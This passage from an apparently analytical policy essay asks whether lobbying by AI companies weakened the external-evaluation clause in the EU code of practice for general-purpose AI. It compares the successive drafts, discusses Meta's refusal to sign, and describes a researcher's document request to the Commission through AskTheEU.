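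If that account is right, the companies could have influenced the clause without asking for anything, because the drafters would only have had to guess what the companies would refuse. Such influence leaves no request to compare with a text, and it is also difficult to test against what happened next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed without openly objecting to external evaluation, which one would expect whether the drafters had softened the clause just enough or it had never been a reason to refuse. Meta's case doesn't settle the question either. Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta had announced its refusal in February 2025, while Corporate Europe Observatory describes a warning that it would not sign without significant changes. Either way, Meta refused the final text despite the exemptions it contained.

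### What would settle the question of cause

Comparing the drafts shows that the companies mostly did not get what they asked for on external evaluation. It cannot show whether the clause is "weaker than it could have been", because that depends on what the drafters would have written without any pressure. Without the companies' resistance, the drafters might have adopted interface's proposal and dropped the exemption for similarly safe models. If the Future of Life Institute, interface and others had not opposed the companies, the drafters might have kept the second draft's looser rule or made the clause optional.

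Few of the records that could show whether lobbying weakened the clause are openly available. In December 2025 a researcher, Mateus Carvalho, used the public request site AskTheEU to ask the Commission for documents on the code's drafting. In February 2026 the Commission listed what it held and asked Carvalho to narrow the request to 15 documents. The Commission's records included about 354 feedback forms on the first draft, 229 general forms on the second and 158 on the third, as well as separate forms for the working group on risk assessment and five sets of workshop minutes.

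Carvalho objected that 15 documents would be too few for serious research and offered to take only the parts about safety and security. The Commission later sent 17 attachments in three batches without describing their contents in the covering messages.

The most useful documents on this clause would be the feedback on the first draft and any minutes of provider workshops from autumn 2024, because the exemptions appeared in the following weeks. If academics and public bodies asked for exemptions as often as companies did, lobbying would be a poor explanation. If almost all the requests came from providers and the drafters followed their wording, the campaigners' claim would hold for external evaluation too.
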